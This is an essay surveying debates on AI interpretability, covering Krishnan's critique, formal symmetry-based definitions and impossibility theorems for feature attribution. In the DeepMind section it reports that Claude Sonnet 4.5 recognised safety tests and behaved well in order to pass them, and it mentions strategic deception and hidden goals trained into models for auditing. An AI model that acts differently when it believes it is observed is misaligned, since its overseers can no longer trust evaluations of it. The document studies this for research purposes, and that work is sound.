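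*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) made a similar complaint three years earlier. The title quotes an imaginary developer who says that doctors will not accept a neural network's cancer diagnosis without an explanation. Lipton asks what exactly the doctors will not accept, what they want, and whether that is reasonable and feasible. He writes that researchers "fail to ask what end the proposed interpretability serves". In lending, for example, people might object that the software doesn't know what a loan is. If they insist on a decision-maker that does know, no explanation of an ordinary machine learning model can satisfy them. Lipton adds that people blame the opacity of neural networks for faults that readable models share. For example, a linear model cannot tell an essential correlation from a spurious one either.

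Lipton also criticises those who dismiss interpretability on the grounds that humans cannot explain their own decisions, and doubts that any of them has stopped asking other people for explanations. Krishnan's case depends less on what humans can do. She has to show that something other than interpretability can achieve each goal. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, tests the substitutes she offers for three of the goals.

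### Justified belief

One goal of interpretability is to have good grounds for believing a model's output. In place of interpretability, Krishnan offers reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. She concludes that people who demand explanations as a basis for trust overlook a respected theory of justification that does not require them, and that their demand may be mistaken if the theory is correct.

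Buijsman replies that a model can be trustworthy in general and still go wrong in an individual case. Models do worse on outliers, cases unlike most of their training data. Krishnan could answer that software can detect outliers without explaining the model. Buijsman agrees, but points out that the software cannot distinguish outliers the model has handled sensibly from those it has handled in an outlandish way. Suppose a model refuses an applicant who earns a whole year's income in three months of fishing. An outlier detector can flag the application as unusual. If an officer also learned that the model had treated the nine months without wages as unemployment, the officer could see that the refusal was a mistake. Buijsman concedes that it is partly an empirical question whether people spot more mistakes when they understand why a model gave an output.

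The bank might instead look up the model's record for people with seasonal incomes, as a reliabilist would naturally suggest, but narrower groups have fewer past cases. If the bank has lent to only 20 such people and the model was right about 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 70% to 97%. For someone unlike any previous borrower there is no record, so information about how the model reached its output becomes more valuable.

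Reliability also depends on the environment. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by the polarised light it reflects. Oil polarises light even more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck. Similarly, a credit model built during full employment may fail in a recession. Smart and colleagues therefore recommend checking regularly that a model still fits the population it serves.

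Besides reliability, Smart and colleagues want moral justification, which requires that people can contest a decision and hold someone accountable for it. They mention prisoners who receive longer sentences because of a risk score and cannot present extenuating circumstances to the model. They attribute this to the model's opacity, but a readable model can have the same defect. Anyone can see how the three-term loan formula works, but it does not account for an applicant's new permanent job. The applicant needs a person with the authority to consider the new job and overrule the formula.

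The human procedures that Smart and colleagues call for could provide such a person. Their argument shows that a good record of predictions does not fully answer a demand for justification, but it does not show that interpretability is the missing part, so most of Krishnan's position stands. Buchholz's applicant Anne, whose form contained transposed digits, could contest the refusal after seeing the salary on file. Other challenges do require knowledge of the model. For example, an applicant who suspected that the model gave too much weight to an old debt would need to know how the model used it.

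### London, Robbins, and Durán and Jongsma

Other philosophers have reached conclusions close to Krishnan's, with arguments that are easier to attack. Buijsman discusses three of them. Alex John London compares opaque models with medical treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. They relied on evidence that the treatments worked, and London thinks people should choose algorithms the same way. He adds that a plausible theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials refuted the theory.

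Buijsman objects that a treatment differs from the decision to use it. Doctors who cannot say how lithium works can still say why they prescribed it, for instance because it helped similar patients in trials. A diagnostic model helps make decisions, so Buijsman thinks it should meet the standard for decisions. This objection shows that someone must be able to give reasons for relying on a tool. But the doctor's reason for prescribing lithium is a record of results, and a hospital that has tested a black box can cite the same kind of record.

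Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the demand for explanation should apply to decisions, not to algorithms. Nobody needs an explanation from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because its moves harm no one. Robbins sees a catch in high-stakes cases, where an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which considerations are acceptable. Robbins argues that anyone who knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program and do without machine learning.

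Buijsman answers that people can often judge a decision without being able to write rules for making it. They can tell whether somebody drives well or has correctly identified a cat, although nobody has defined a cat in a way that a programmer could use. The lending case supports Buijsman, because an officer may know that a postcode is a bad reason for refusing a loan without knowing how much weight to give income.

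Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend reliabilism in medicine and add a regress argument. Suppose that a second program, P, explains a black box, A, by producing an attractive picture of what A did. The user has no reason to believe the picture unless P is transparent too, so the problem has only moved from A to P. Buijsman separates two worries. One is that P is itself a black box, which is usually untrue, since most explanation methods do not use machine learning. The other is that P may describe A wrongly. Users can check some explanations for this directly. For example, the bank can test the £45,000 statement by running the application again with the higher income. Linear approximations and decision trees are harder to check, but that is a problem with particular methods and does not lead to a regress.

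Krishnan's argument doesn't need the regress, because she doesn't have to show that explanations are impossible. The positive theory, "computational reliabilism", doesn't need it either. Durán presents the theory in *Beyond Transparency* as externalist, meaning that a belief can be justified by facts the believer does not know about the process that produced it.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote describes reliabilism as one of two "revisionary" alternatives to post-hoc explanation in healthcare, along with models that are interpretable by design. Grote considers opacity a problem insofar as it may stop a model from working well on new patients, or stop clinicians and machines from making good decisions together. Like Krishnan's argument, this view treats opacity as bad only in relation to a purpose. But someone who holds it can still conclude that doctors need an interpretable model for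 that purpose.

### Discrimination, and goals that nobody can fully state

Krishnan proposes examining outcomes and training data to prevent discrimination. A bank can audit its outcomes, using artificial applications if its real ones include too few people from some group. If outcomes differ between groups, the bank can search the training data for the source, such as old decisions by prejudiced loan officers. Krishnan allows that interpretability may help as "one tool among many".

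Buijsman thinks this conclusion is fair, but that such measures may miss some problems in practice. People might find more of these problems, or find them faster, if they could also understand the model.

Doshi-Velez and Kim raise a more general difficulty when they claim that people need interpretability where they cannot completely state what they want. An audit can test only for differences that someone has thought of. Even a bank with a full list of characteristics would have trouble testing combinations of them, because ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups, and 10,000 applicants would average fewer than ten per group. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Nobody meant to build gender bias into embeddings, and people noticed it only afterwards.

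Doshi-Velez and Kim find the same incompleteness outside ethics. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A clinical system may optimize a stand-in for its real goal, for example by choosing the treatment that best controls cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking it. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, can also conflict, and people may not know in advance how much of one they would give up for the other.

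Like Krishnan, Doshi-Velez and Kim treat interpretability as a means to other goals. They describe it as a popular fallback for criteria that nobody can fully quantify. Krishnan asks people to name their goals only "where possible", so the two positions differ mainly on how often that is possible. Suppose an analyst reads a credit model and finds that it penalises people who apply late at night. The bank has no rule against this, but the analyst may object to it immediately. The bank can then forbid the pattern and test for it without looking inside the model again. Interpretability would then be most useful for discovering what to test for, and Krishnan's substitutes would be enough for the testing. Her list of solutions would need to include some way of making such discoveries, although people can also make them by looking at outputs or data.

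### Weighing an output against other evidence

The remaining goal is to combine a model's output with other information. Krishnan describes the problem as how to turn several sources into one decision and a level of confidence in it. She answers that people need to know which indicators a model tracks, meaning which facts its output depends on. If a model and a human expert track different indicators, she counts them as independent sources, so their agreement is a reason for more confidence. If they track the same indicators, agreement suggests that the expert is processing the data well but adds no fully independent evidence. People can find out which indicators a model tracks by examining its training data and testing how its output responds to different features, without following the steps of its calculation.

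A calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose one in five applicants defaults, so the odds of default are 1 to 4. A loan officer has doubts about defaulters three times as often as about people who repay, and the model flags defaulters three times as often too. If the officer doubts an applicant, the odds of default rise to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If the model also flags the applicant, and its mistakes are unrelated to the officer's, the odds rise to 9 to 4, or 69%. But if the model only repeats what the officer saw in the same records, the probability stays at 43%.

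However, an officer and a model that use different indicators can still make the same mistakes. If the officer uses income and the model uses postcodes, both may be wrong about a careful saver who earns little and lives in a poor district. The bank can count how often both have been wrong about the same past borrowers. The possibility of shared mistakes is a correction to Krishnan's account, but counting them is another solution that does not require anyone to interpret the model.

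Buijsman's objection concerns cases where the officer and the model disagree. Suppose both take an applicant's two recent defaults into account. The officer would approve the loan because the applicant was ill at the time, but the model's score is above the threshold for refusal. Knowing that both used the defaults does not settle which of them gave the defaults the more appropriate weight. When people disagree like this, they ask each other for reasons. It would help to know that the application is unlike the model's training data, but Buijsman thinks this is less informative than reasons would be. He also notes that agreement should not raise anyone's confidence if the person and the model have the same bias.

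Krishnan could suggest that the bank check whether the model or the officer was right more often in past disagreements. But the bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it makes the loan, and the officer may have seen few applicants whose defaults followed an illness. So Buijsman's objection is strong for rare cases and weaker for common ones. The objection also assumes that an explanation of the model would work like another person's reasons. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes a hopeful view of such explanations, arguing that even those that only approximate a black box can make teams of clinicians and AI systems more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions.

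### Uses that Krishnan leaves open

Krishnan names two cases in which people may still need interpretability. One is science, where researchers want causal explanations and new discoveries, which accurate predictions alone do not provide. The other is public trust. Society may refuse to accept opaque models in some settings, partly because experts say models should be explainable. This reason depends on what people will accept, whether or not they are right, so it would weaken if the experts changed their minds.

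She also writes that *Against Interpretability* "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". An engineer can therefore accept her conclusion and still use the word "interpretability", provided the engineer can say what it is for.

Buijsman adds contesting decisions, accountability, control and fixing faulty models to the list of goals. He doubts that input features and outcome measures can do everything that reasons do when people explain their actions to one another, but says he has not given a positive argument for requiring explanations. He expects the need for explanations to vary with the stakes and with how well people can catch mistakes by other means, so it may differ between medical diagnosis and credit scoring. Buijsman has since set out reasons for a requirement in *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026).

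### Buchholz's method for choosing an explanation

Buchholz turns Krishnan's point into a procedure. Someone who wants an explanation should specify its topic (what to explain), its stakeholder (who will receive it) and its goal (what they need it for). These determine which instruments, or explanation methods, are suitable. The procedure comes from means-end epistemology, the view that people ought to adopt a method if and only if it furthers their aims as inquirers. In practice, one starts with the goal, works out what kind of explanation would serve it, and then chooses a method.

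Buchholz classifies four existing methods in this way. One explains an image classifier's decisions in words, for example by saying that a bird is a Western Grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow beak and a red eye.

| Method | Topic | Stakeholder | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Predictions in one region of the data | People who operate the system or act on its outputs | Trust in the system |
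| Counterfactual statements | The relation between input and output | People affected by the decision | Information, grounds to contest the decision, and guidance for next time |
| Descriptions of decisive features in an image | The relation between input and output | People who operate the system or act on its outputs | Trust in the system |
| Descriptions of what a self-driving car's system attends to | The system's internal state | People who operate the system or act on its outputs | Anticipating what the car will do |

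The same method can suit one goal and not another. Buchholz reports an objection that counterfactual statements are suitable for contesting a decision but not as guidance for next time, because they ignore causal relations. For example, an applicant might change jobs to earn £45,000, and the bank might then refuse the loan because the new job is too recent. The statement was true for a change in income alone, but changing jobs also reduced the applicant's time in their current job.

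The method also shows that a demand for transparency is incomplete unless it specifies what it is meant to help people understand. Buchholz says that neither the EU's data protection law nor its draft AI Act specified this exactly.

The procedure is narrower than Krishnan's argument in one respect. It always ends with a method of explanation, because Buchholz regards explainable AI as fundamentally an epistemic enterprise. A bank that wanted to stop discriminating would learn from it which explanation to give an auditor, even though an outcome audit might serve better. To follow Krishnan fully, the bank would have to start with its goal and accept that it might not need an explanation.

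### Pragmatic interpretability at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team changed direction in late 2025 for similar reasons. The team advises researchers to name their goal before they choose a method, and to try the simplest methods first. It says this is no longer mechanistic interpretability, but adds that "semantics are unimportant here". It does not want researchers to limit themselves "artificially" to work that resembles the older kind. Krishnan likewise says that the focus on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space".

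The team's main example, which Nanda also cites, comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. The researchers compared the model's internal values on a single pair of contrasting prompts and found a direction that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough for their purpose.

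The team contrasts this with its own work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal values into many features that people can try to name. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress largely by how accurately the features reproduced the original values. Researchers improved that measure without knowing how much a given improvement mattered. This problem is close to Krishnan's complaint about technical properties that nobody can check against a clear concept. The team learned more from practical tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built from the readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this proved largely false.

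Sparse autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. The team found that when researchers already had a clear question, they did better to build a dataset for studying it. This is some evidence for using interpretability to find a problem and other methods to test for it, as the late-night loan applications suggested.

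The team keeps more of interpretability than Krishnan's argument requires. It still works with the inside of models, because its members have special skills there, and it accepts understanding as a goal when researchers can test that understanding. In one such test, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and others who don't know the goal try to find it.

The essay also warns that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law), and this applies to Krishnan's substitutes. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. Similarly, a bank that had to equalise refusal rates between two groups could do so by lending to random members of one group, which would be unfair to the stronger applicants it refused. The team recommends continuing to compare the measure with the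 goal. When nobody can state the goal completely, people have to judge that comparison for themselves, and they may want to look inside the model.

Some critics think the Google DeepMind team asks for goals too early. A commenter on the team's essay argues that people can hardly ever say in advance how a major breakthrough will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so before they had their theories. The objection has less force against Krishnan, because she allows that people may need interpretability for some uses, including scientific discovery.

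## Mathematical definitions and what has been proved about them

Since 2025 a group of computer scientists has used mathematics to try to give "interpretability" the precise meaning that Krishnan found lacking. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call research on interpretable AI "ill-posed" because researchers have not agreed on a formal definition, and their informal definitions give an engineer little idea of how to build an interpretable model.

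### Inference equivariance

Their own definition formalises an older idea, that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly predict its results. They draw it as a diagram, which amounts to this equation:

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every possible input x

Here x is the information about one case, m is the model, h is the user's own way of drawing a conclusion from the same information, and τ (tau) translates the model's codes into the user's words. On the left, the model computes an answer, which is then translated. On the right, the input is translated first, and the user works out the answer. If the two answers always match, the model has inference equivariance for that user, and Barbiero and colleagues call it interpretable to that user.

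Suppose a loan model has two yes-or-no inputs, one for a recent default and one for a stable job. It codes an applicant with a recent default and no stable job as (1, 0) and returns 1, which τ translates as "refuse". A loan officer who hears "a recent default, no stable job" and concludes "refuse" has matched the model in this case, with three left to check.

The equation requires only that the answers match. An officer who gets them right by a rule of thumb satisfies it without following any of the model's calculations, so the condition is weaker than simulatability. The definition also allows for degrees, because a model is partially interpretable if the equation holds for only some inputs. In principle every function is interpretable, because it only needs some translation and some user that make the equation true.

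The translation itself can introduce errors. If a model refuses anyone with a recent default or unpaid rent, and the translation swaps the two labels, the officer would still predict every refusal correctly but would give some applicants the wrong reason. Barbiero and colleagues discuss such cases, in which several translations fit the model equally well, and conclude that developers need more information to pick the right one.

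Post-hoc explanations add a second equation. When a simple model stands in for a black box, the simple model has to match the black box, and the user has to match the simple model.

### Checking a loan model with 20 inputs

To be certain that the equation holds, someone has to check every possible combination of inputs. A loan model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. An officer who spent ten seconds on each and worked 40 hours a week would need about 73 weeks. Checking only the bank's past applications wouldn't be enough, because 10,000 applicants would cover fewer than 1% of the combinations, and agreement on those doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest. Each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations, so a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions.

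Barbiero and colleagues propose to shorten the check by having the model pass its inputs through a few intermediate variables, which they call concepts. Suppose the 20 inputs (D = 20) reduce to four concepts (K = 4): steady income, heavy debts, past trouble with repayment, and a long relationship with the bank. The authors then require three things:

- The concepts keep the information that matters. In notation, I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X), where X stands for the original inputs, C for the concepts and Y for the output. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.
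- Nothing else affects the output once the concepts are known: I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0 for every input Xⱼ that is not itself one of the concepts.
- The translation is sound, meaning that it preserves what each concept applies to. If the model's variable covers certain applicants, the user's phrase "heavy debts" has to cover the same ones.

Under these conditions the user has to compare at most 2ᴷ combinations of concepts. For the loan model that is 16, which an officer could compare in under three minutes.

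The 16 comparisons save work, but they test only how the model gets from concepts to a decision. They assume that the translation is sound, which requires the model to assign "heavy debts" to the same applicants an officer would. Somebody still has to establish this, and it depends on the original 20 inputs.

The paper's theorem also states that these conditions are necessary for any check shorter than the full one. This claim is too strong, because its proof assumes that checking means listing cases. Suppose the officer and the model both use a linear score, and the officer knows that the model does. The officer can compare the two scores for an applicant with a "no" on every input, and then for the 20 applicants with a single "yes". Those 21 comparisons determine every weight, and therefore the scores for all 1,048,576 cases, without using any concepts.

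The paper also recommends simple structure as an aid. A model that combined its 20 inputs two at a time would need 19 small steps with four cases each, so a user who could inspect the steps separately would need to make 76 comparisons.

### Four symmetries

In January 2026 much the same group revised the definition. A symmetry, in mathematics, is a transformation that leaves some structure unchanged, as a quarter turn does to a square. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that only a definition in these terms leads to conditions that people can test and design for. They now describe a user's ability to predict the output as "essential (but not enough)", and list four conditions:

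- Inference equivariance, as before, except that the model and the user may both give probabilities: τ(P(x)) = Pₕ(τ(x)), where P is the model and Pₕ is the user's mental model of it.
- Information invariance. The model can be split into a step from the inputs X to a much smaller summary Z and a step from Z to the output Y, without losing anything relevant. In notation, P(Y|X) is the composition of P(Z|X) and P(Y|Z), with H(Z) ≪ H(X), where H measures the amount of information.
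- Concept-closure invariance. Translating a concept does not change what it applies to: β(τ(T)) = β(T), where T is a description such as "heavy debts" and β(T) is the set of all cases that fit it.
- Structural invariance. The model belongs to a family of functions that the user can reason about. In notation, E₁ = E₂ ∘ F. F pairs each interpretable model with one of the user's mental models, E₁ and E₂ locate the two of them among all probabilistic models, and the equation requires both to have the same location.

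The fourth condition makes the user's abilities part of the definition. The paper's example is a model whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is "yes". A bank might use such a rule to flag joint applications that only one partner has signed. A student who can think only in weighted sums cannot represent this rule, because no weighted sum is high when either partner alone has signed and low when neither or both have. A researcher who can also think in terms of bends in a line can represent it, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

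These conditions exclude much current practice. Barbiero and colleagues reject feature attribution because it works with the original inputs and does not guarantee a smaller summary. They also reject models that compute human concepts and then feed them into an unrestricted neural network, because a user doesn't know what kind of function to expect from it.

### The Standard Interpretable Model

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, which appeared in June 2026 with several of the same authors, starts by describing a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary and limited time for calculation. It derives three symmetries from this description. In its notation, z is an applicant's data, g·z is the same data after some change g, f is the model, and c(z) is the list of scores the model gives the applicant on the shared concepts.

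The first condition concerns meaning. If a change makes an applicant more indebted in the user's eyes, the model's score for "indebted" must rise too:

c_w(g·z) = ρ(c_w(z)), with ρ(s) > s

Here w is the word "indebted", c_w is the model's score for it, and ρ (rho) is the effect of the change on that score. Only the direction of the effect matters, not its size.

According to the second condition, a change that leaves all the concepts alone must leave the output alone:

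f(g·z) = f(z) whenever c(g·z) = c(z)

If two applicants have the same concept scores, a different postcode cannot earn them different decisions.

The third condition restricts how the model combines concepts:

(g·f_u)(c) = f_u(c)

The function f_u gives the model's output as the concepts vary and everything else, u, stays fixed, and g now transforms the function itself. For a user who reasons in terms of straight-line relationships, g replaces the value at each point with the average of the values at equal distances on either side. This leaves a straight line unchanged but alters the square function, whose value at 3 is 9, while the average of its values at 2 and 4 is (4 + 16) / 2 = 10.

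Predicting the output is no longer a condition in its own right. The authors regard simulatability as part of the third one.

Each condition comes with a measure of how badly a model violates it, and the authors applied some of these measures to existing systems. They made increasingly red copies of an image of a handwritten digit and tested whether three vision-language models could put them in order. The models mostly disagreed with one another and often with the true order, and two of them could change their answer when the same pair of images appeared in reverse. In another test, the language model Qwen2.5 wrote out its reasoning along with its answer. It consistently scored above 0.8 on a scale where 0 means that the second condition holds and 1 means the worst possible violation. The authors infer that the answer depended largely on information missing from the written reasoning.

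They also claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Their experiments with small language models support a weaker claim. A model that predicted the next word from 623 concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a second component that could use any other information closed most of the gap. But this component lets the output vary when the concepts do not, which violates the second condition. When the component was switched off, the perplexity returned to roughly the level of the concept-only model. The design usefully keeps an interpretable part inside an accurate model, but that part is much less accurate on its own.

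In the paper's comparison, LIME, SHAP and even logistic regression fail all three conditions because they assume that the inputs already mean something to the user. This objection is fair when the inputs are pixels, but much weaker for a credit model whose inputs are income and recent defaults.

### What attributions cannot reveal

A different line of work takes an existing kind of explanation and asks what anyone can infer from it. The best-known result is in Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024. It covers attribution methods with two properties:

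- Completeness: the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output, or Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], where Φⱼ is the share of feature j and E[f(X)] is the average.
- Linearity: if the model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's share depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference case to the actual one. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients.

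The theorem also assumes, first, that features vary continuously, as income does, and that the comparison data include some cases outside the neighbourhood of the case in question. Second, it assumes that the possible models are varied enough to include functions made of straight pieces, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

Suppose two credit models use only income, and both give an applicant on £30,000 a risk score of 0.6 and have an average score of 0.4 over all applicants. By completeness, income's attribution is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in both. Yet as income rises above £30,000, the score may fall in the first model and rise in the second. A pay rise would then help the applicant under the first model and hurt them under the second, although the attributions are the same. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any behaviour near the applicant, because one can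 always change the model's scores far from the applicant's income until the attribution equals the desired number.

Suppose a user looks at an attribution and tries to tell whether a model's score rises or falls with income near this applicant. Let sensitivity be the user's chance of being right about a rising model, and specificity the chance of being right about a falling one, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. Then:

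specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who recognises every rising model at least 90% of the time will therefore be right about some falling models no more than 10% of the time. Someone who ignored the attribution and said "rising" 90% of the time would do equally well, so in the worst case the methods are no better than guessing. This does not mean that half of all SHAP readings are wrong, and for a linear model these methods recover the behaviour exactly.

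To test whether the problem arises in practice, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They used attributions to judge whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and a related method sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

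Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task exactly and then querying the model. A bank that wants to know whether £35,000 would be enough can enter £35,000. For a model that has ten features and whose output cannot change too fast, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of the features that matter, with no false alarms. If a model has 20 yes-or-no inputs, an analyst can switch each one in turn and needs only 20 more runs to find the effect of each single change for this applicant, though not the effects of changes in combination.

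### Later work on the limits of explanations

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the inquiry to other methods. They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that agree with the prediction the user has seen. An explanation narrows this set further. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of answers on a random sample of other cases.

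By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if it could be any differentiable (smooth) function. For example, the £45,000 statement can be true even if the model would refuse the same applicant at £46,000. The methods become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough, for example that the tree has limited depth or that the output changes no faster than a certain rate. Günther and colleagues regard the earlier impossibility theorem as support for their conjecture that only simple functions allow useful local explanations everywhere. A bank should therefore publish such limits along with the explanation.

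*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when two features carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across training runs, and always place one feature above the other. Suppose a bank retrains a model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce equally accurate models, one relying on income and the other on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking must give the same order for both. The authors verified the proof in Lean, a proof checker.

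In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. They suggest averaging SHAP values over at least 25 trained models and reporting a tie where the features cannot be separated. They do not claim that SHAP describes any single model wrongly. An average over 25 models describes what the data support, but a single model refused the applicant, so the average may not describe what happened in that case.

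### Whether a stipulated definition is enough

Each impossibility result specifies a question about a model, such as whether its score rises with income, and proves something about the answers without needing a definition of "interpretability". Krishnan thinks researchers should work this way. The definitions by symmetry are more ambitious, because they are meant to establish which properties should be called interpretability.

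Their defenders can say that a stipulated definition only needs to be useful. Engineers specify tensile or compressive strength and measure it, without arguing over which is really "strength". Barbiero and colleagues make a similar reply to the computer scientist Kevin Murphy, who holds that there will never be a universal mathematical definition of interpretability because so much depends on the user and the task. They answer that a universal definition can still take the user into account. *The Standard Interpretable Model* compares its premises to Euclid's postulates, since different postulates produce different geometries, each internally consistent. Once the premises are fixed, whether a model satisfies them is an objective matter. The tests with the red images also found faults that checking accuracy alone could have missed.

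One objection is that the definitions only replace the question of what interpretability means with the question of who the user is and what that user needs. A bank that wants its network to count as interpretable can choose a user who knows enough mathematics for the conditions to be met, and the equations don't rule this out. The number of conditions went from one to four to three in under a year, and the latest version leaves open whether the list is complete. Each version is precise, but choosing between them required a judgment about what users need, which could not be derived from the mathematics.

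The conditions can also hold for a model that nobody should use. A rule that refuses every woman satisfies every condition in all three papers, because applicants and officers know what "woman" means, the output depends only on whether the applicant is a woman, and anyone can predict it.

The stipulated definitions therefore answer the charge of vagueness for a named user and vocabulary, but they do not answer Krishnan's further question about what the property is for. A proof also cannot show that real loan officers reason as h does. *The Standard Interpretable Model* leaves the choice of premises, and claims about what people can predict, to user studies.

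## Judging an explanation by the understanding it gives

A loan officer can use a rule of thumb to predict a model's outputs without knowing why the rule works, so many philosophers expect more from an explanation than correct predictions. On an epistemic standard, a good explanation lets a person combine information about the model with what they already know (epistemic integration) and draw correct conclusions. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because they have been in their job for less than two years. The applicant knows when the job started, works out that they will reach two years in March, and decides to reapply then. Krishnan's problem of weighing a model's output against other evidence is related, but there the new information is the output itself.

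### Fleisher's definitions

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, bases a theory of interpretability on this standard. Following the philosopher Angela Potochnik, he holds that a person understands why something happened if they grasp an explanation of it. An explanation is information about the causal patterns relevant to what happened. A causal pattern is a regularity, possibly with exceptions, in how changing one thing while holding others fixed changes another. To grasp the explanation, the person must accept it and be able to use its information; a feeling of insight is not enough. Understanding comes in degrees, so a climate scientist can give a layperson some understanding of wildfires without passing on everything the scientist knows.

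Fleisher then defines the field's three main terms:

- A model is interpretable for a person if and only if that person can understand it to a sufficient degree.
- A model is transparent to a person under exactly the same condition.
- A model is explainable to a person if and only if it comes with a method whose output puts that person in a position to understand why the model made its decision.

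Fleisher offers these definitions partly as an answer to Krishnan, who had complained that nobody specifies what understanding an algorithm involves. The definitions help, because researchers can test whether a person can use a piece of information. But "to a sufficient degree" has no meaning until someone says what the understanding is for, so Krishnan could accept the definitions and still ask people to state their goal.

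### The rationalisation objection

Critics of post-hoc explanation say that it produces rationalisations, meaning plausible stories that need not match the real reasons for an output. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher reconstructs the objection as an argument with three premises:

1. A post-hoc explanation relies on a second model that does not compute the same function as the black box.
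2. The second model is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives different answers.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

These premises would imply that post-hoc explanations do not provide much understanding. Fleisher grants the first two but rejects the third, because scientific models have the same two defects. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas as if its molecules never interacted. The more complicated van der Waals equation accounts for their interactions, yet students who learn the simpler law still come to understand something about gases. Philosophers call such deliberate misrepresentations idealisations. Biologists idealise further to explain why vampire bats share food with bats that failed to feed. Their model treats the population as infinite and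 reproduction as asexual, which isolates the long-term benefit of returning favours.

Fleisher describes three benefits of idealisation, which he also treats as signs that a misrepresentation is more than a mistake. Idealisation simplifies, it shows which factors make no difference (as the gas law does by setting molecular interactions to zero), and it focuses attention on one causal pattern among many. He finds all three in LIME, whose linear equation is simple enough to work out on paper, gives unimportant features no weight, and covers only cases close to the applicant's own. An applicant probably has more use for knowing the effect of a small rise in income than the effect of an enormous change in their existing loans.

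Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that this shows only that such methods aim at idealisation, not that they achieve it. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This simplification put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it. The gas law, by contrast, distorts only factors that make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature. Physicists can check this by adding more accurate terms and watching their contribution shrink.

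Sullivan proposes similar checks for explanations. Let b be the black box, e the simpler model that explains it, and X the applicant's full set of features:

- Map: e(x) = b(x) for every input x.
- Elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

The first check requires the two models to agree everywhere. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement, and LIME often did worse. Even complete agreement would not prove that the explanation picks out the right features. Elimination tests this directly by removing the supposedly irrelevant features and checking whether the decision stays the same, but someone has to repeat it for every decision. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had done this. Testers also need a convention for what counts as removal, because a credit model needs a value for every input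 and the result may depend on which value they substitute.

The audience matters too, since most loan applicants do not know where LIME fails. *Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022) accepts that an idealisation can suit one audience and not another. Sullivan also warns of "explanation hacking", which means using the flexibility of these methods to show people only explanations they will find agreeable.

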